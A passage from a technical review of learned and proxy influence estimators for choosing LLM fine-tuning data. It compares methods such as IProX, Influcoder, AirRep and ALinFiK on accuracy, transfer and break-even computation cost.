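*C<sub>h</sub>* measures how large the layer's inputs typically are in each direction, and *C<sub>δ</sub>* does the same for its output gradients. After keeping the largest components of *S*, IProX reverses the rescaling. For example, if a layer has two separate weights, 3 and 2, and only one can be kept, the ordinary method keeps the 3. But if the inputs to the second weight are typically five times as large as those to the first, the rescaled values are 3 and 10, so IProX keeps the 2.

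Small errors add up over many layers, so a second stage trains the proxy to produce gradients similar to the target model's. If *G* is the target model's gradient for *W*, then by the chain rule the gradients for *A* and *B* should be *GB*<sup>⊤</sup> and *A*<sup>⊤</sup>*G*. Training reduces the angle between these and the proxy's actual gradients, and a further loss term keeps the proxy's predictions close to the target model's. The two stages together use 1% of the pool.

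On Llama-3.2-3B, building the proxy took 5 to 7 minutes and scoring with it took 38 to 44, for a total of 43 to 51 minutes. Scoring with the full model took about 90 minutes. The table shows the results of fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on the top 5% of Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions. The results are averaged over MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA.

| What scores the pool | Parameters | Average after fine-tuning |
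|---|---|---|
| The target model itself | 3 billion | 49.05 |
| IProX, light compression | 2.5 billion | 48.97 |
| IProX, medium compression | 1.8 billion | 47.94 |
| IProX, heavy compression | 1.3 billion | 47.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 47.35 |
| The target model with 30% of its layers removed | – | 46.16 |
| A trained influence scorer | 1 billion | 45.70 |

Llama-3.2-1B took about 40 minutes and didn't have to be built, so IProX is worth using only if it chooses better data. The heavily compressed version barely does. The lightly compressed version does better, by 1.6 points. But it has only a sixth fewer parameters than the target model, so parameter count alone doesn't explain why scoring took half as long.

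The 3.3-point lead over the trained influence scorer is weak evidence against learned estimators in general. The scorer was a frozen Llama-3.2-1B with one new output layer trained on 1% of Dolly, about 150 examples. Kachler and colleagues trained their whole encoder and needed 300 examples to overtake the proxies. The comparison also has no random subset, so it doesn't show whether the scorer learned anything useful.

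### Landmarks and repeated labels

Another way to reduce the number of gradients needed is to compute them for a few examples and pass the resulting scores on to similar ones. Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, do this with 4,096 "landmark" examples. Their full formula includes the curvature of the target loss, but they found that this term made almost no difference at ordinary learning rates. Dropping it leaves a gradient similarity much like the one in LESS. They match examples to landmarks using embeddings built from Jacobian-vector products, which measure how a network responds to a small change in a chosen direction and take less computation than a full gradient.

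The method doesn't train a network to predict the scores, but like a learned estimator, it assumes that examples with similar embeddings have similar influence. It chose data up to 3.5 times as fast as existing methods, and the results were usually as good or better. It needed more than 2,048 landmarks to beat RDS+, which uses hidden states and needs no gradients.

All the methods so far label their examples once, although the model changes as it trains. *MATES* (2024), a method for choosing pretraining data, repeats the labelling at regular intervals. Each time, it measures how training on individual held-out examples changes the current model's performance on a reference set, and uses the results to update a small influence model, which then chooses the next batch of data. Random noise in the selection keeps the data varied. *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025)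 presents a successor to MATES that also accounts for how the chosen examples relate to one another. *BLISS* (2026) is also designed to avoid judging data at one fixed moment, and uses a small model to imitate how the larger one learns over time.

Pan and colleagues argue the opposite, that scores from early in training remain valid because an example's gradient soon stops changing direction. They show that gradients at consecutive checkpoints become almost parallel, but small turns can add up. Over ten checkpoints, if each gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the one before, an angle of about 11 degrees, the first and last could still be more than 90 degrees apart. Their better evidence is that ALinFiK found roughly 3,000 hidden "Howdy!" examples from an early checkpoint onwards, though that pattern was unusually easy to spot.

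### Agreement with the labels and with retraining

The table compares how well the estimators reproduce their training targets, how well they predict the results of retraining, and how far they transfer. The second column includes fine-tuning trials only as indirect evidence.

| Estimator | Agreement with its training signal | Agreement with retraining | Transfer to new data or models |
|---|---|---|---|
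| NN-CIFT | Squared error only | Fine-tuning trials | Unseen examples from the same dataset |
| Influcoder | Rank correlation of 0.60 on familiar data | No direct test | Rank correlation of 0.06 on web text |
| ALinFiK | Finds about as many hidden examples as gradient methods | Slightly higher loss after removing its top 10% | New labels for each target set |
| IProX | Rank correlation on a small synthetic network | Fine-tuning trials | Any text, but a new proxy for each model |
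| GPTfluence | Rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.98 with final losses | The same figures | Unseen training examples |
| AirRep | Average linear datamodeling score of 0.26 | The same figure | Other instruction datasets, larger models and another model family |

To test ALinFiK, Pan and colleagues removed the 10% of a Wikipedia dataset that it ranked highest and retrained Llama-3.2-1B five times. Perplexity rose from 19.660 to 19.717. It rose to 19.679 when they removed a random 10%, to 19.708 when they removed LoGra's top 10%, and to 19.715 when they removed RapidIn's. This is the order one would hope for, but the whole range is 0.3% of the perplexity.

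IProX shows why fine-tuning results are a poor measure of how well a proxy's influence scores agree with the model's. For Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning on data selected with a lightly compressed proxy gave an average of 65.3, compared with 64.7 for data selected with the model itself. Identical influence scores would have selected the same data and tied, so the proxy's higher average came either from chance or from departing from the model's scores. Agreement also depends on which gradients are used. Kachler and colleagues left IProX out of their comparison because its scores, which use gradients for the full weights, agreed too poorly with scores from LoRA gradients.

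An estimator that learns from gradient scores also learns their systematic errors. Suppose each score is the sum of the example's true effect, a bias that depends on something visible in the text, and random error. LESS, for instance, tends to favour some kinds of target, apparently those with short answers. An encoder can detect whether an answer is short, so its training loss falls when it reproduces the bias, and training on more labels makes it reproduce the bias more accurately.

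Random errors, by contrast, vary from one example to the next and partly cancel out, because a small network has to give similar texts similar scores. The network can therefore end up better than the estimator it learned to copy. This may be why ALinFiK found more of the hidden examples than RapidIn did with all three models where both were run, even though ALinFiK's labels use RapidIn's gradient compression.

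Labels from retraining don't contain the gradient method's bias. If short answers don't help, models trained on subsets with many of them won't have lower losses, and AirRep's ranking loss penalises it for scoring those subsets higher. But these labels are limited because they describe a small model trained for two epochs on 1,000 examples, and they measure loss rather than answer quality.

They also contain very little information about any one example. Each round draws 100 subsets of 1,000 examples from a set of 100,000, so an example appears in about one subset, along with 999 others. AirRep can learn an example's effect only by combining evidence from many similar texts. It should therefore be better at judging kinds of examples than at spotting a single unusual one.

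### New data and new models

Influcoder's accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar text. After it was trained on examples from Dolly, its ranking of other Dolly examples had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the gradient ranking. On FineWeb, a collection of web pages, the correlation was 0.06, close to that of a random ranking.

AirRep transferred much better in its tests. The version trained on UltraChat, ordinary chat conversations with no harmful content, still scored 46.1 on SafeRLHF. But this doesn't establish that retraining labels transfer better than gradient labels, because AirRep's test sets all consist of instructions and responses, while web pages are a different kind of text, and AirRep trained on far more data. Testing Influcoder on AirRep's retrained subsets, and AirRep on web text, would separate these explanations.

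AirRep also works for models other than the one it learned from. Sun and colleagues trained it only on outcomes from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and used it to predict the losses of larger models in the same family, up to 7 billion parameters. On FLAN, it did about as well as the best gradient methods, which needed far more computation. It also beat LoGra at predicting the losses of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, even when LoGra used that model's own gradients. This suggests that Qwen and Llama models respond to data in similar ways, at least in short fine-tuning runs.

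Such transfer is valuable because a 0.5-billion-parameter model can feasibly be retrained 10,000 times, which is usually infeasible for a 7-billion-parameter model. Influcoder needs such transfer less because its gradient labels can come directly from the target model. Kachler and colleagues expect a limit, however, because a very large model may respond to data in ways too complex for a small encoder to capture.

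### Break-even points

The break-even point is the number of examples beyond which a learned estimator has recovered its set-up cost. If *C* is the set-up time, and *c*<sub>old</sub> and *c*<sub>new</sub> are the times per example for the existing method and the estimator, it is

$$N^{*} = \frac{C}{c_{\text{old}} - c_{\text{new}}}$$

The result depends heavily on the method used for comparison. The estimates in the table below are calculated from the published times, assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of examples.

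| Estimator | Existing method | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Influcoder, main experiment | LESS on a 1.7-billion-parameter proxy | 7,100 |
| Influcoder, main experiment | LoGra on the same proxy | 25,000 |
| Influcoder, main experiment | LoGra on the 4-billion-parameter target | About 13,000 (estimate) |
| Influcoder, toxicity task | LESS on the target | About 540 (estimate) |
| Influcoder, toxicity task | Plain gradient similarity on the target | About 2,000 (estimate) |
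| AirRep, smaller training set | LoGra | 475,000 |
| AirRep, full training set | LoGra | About 17 million (estimate) |

For the 20,000 pool and target examples in the running example, Influcoder would take less time than LESS but more than LoGra on the proxy. It might still be worth the extra time, because its ranking matched the target model's more closely than the proxy's did.

The toxicity task has a much lower break-even point partly because Influcoder needed only 1,400 labelled examples there, compared with 4,500 in the main experiment. Labelling an example takes as long as scoring it with the method that produces the labels, so an estimator can't break even against that method until it has scored at least as many examples as it was trained on. On the toxicity task, Influcoder breaks even against plain gradient similarity at about 2,000 examples, not far above the minimum of 1,400.

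AirRep's break-even figure of 475,000 examples is for a version trained on about 100,000 examples instead of 10 million. That was enough training to beat LoGra at a low-storage setting, where LoGra's average linear datamodeling score was 13.8. Both methods had used 5.6 GPU-hours at the break-even point, so LoGra processed about 85,000 examples per GPU-hour. With 24 GPU-hours, AirRep could score more than 100 million examples and LoGra about 2 million.

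The version that scored 26.2 took much longer to train. The fine-tuning runs took about 20 hours on eight A100 GPUs and the encoder took another 5 hours on eight GPUs, or 200 GPU-hours in total. LoGra could score 17 million examples in the same GPU time, which is more than most fine-tuning pools contain. But AirRep's transfer results suggest that many people could use the finished encoder on a new dataset or model without repeating this training.

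Influcoder can lose its time advantage over LoGra if it transfers poorly between data sources. It breaks even with LoGra at 25,000 examples, so it would take less time on a single pool of 50,000. But if that pool consists of ten sources of 5,000 examples, each different enough to need its own labels and training, no source reaches the break-even point and LoGra takes less time overall. Refreshing the labels as the model changes has the same effect, because each refresh adds to the set-up time.
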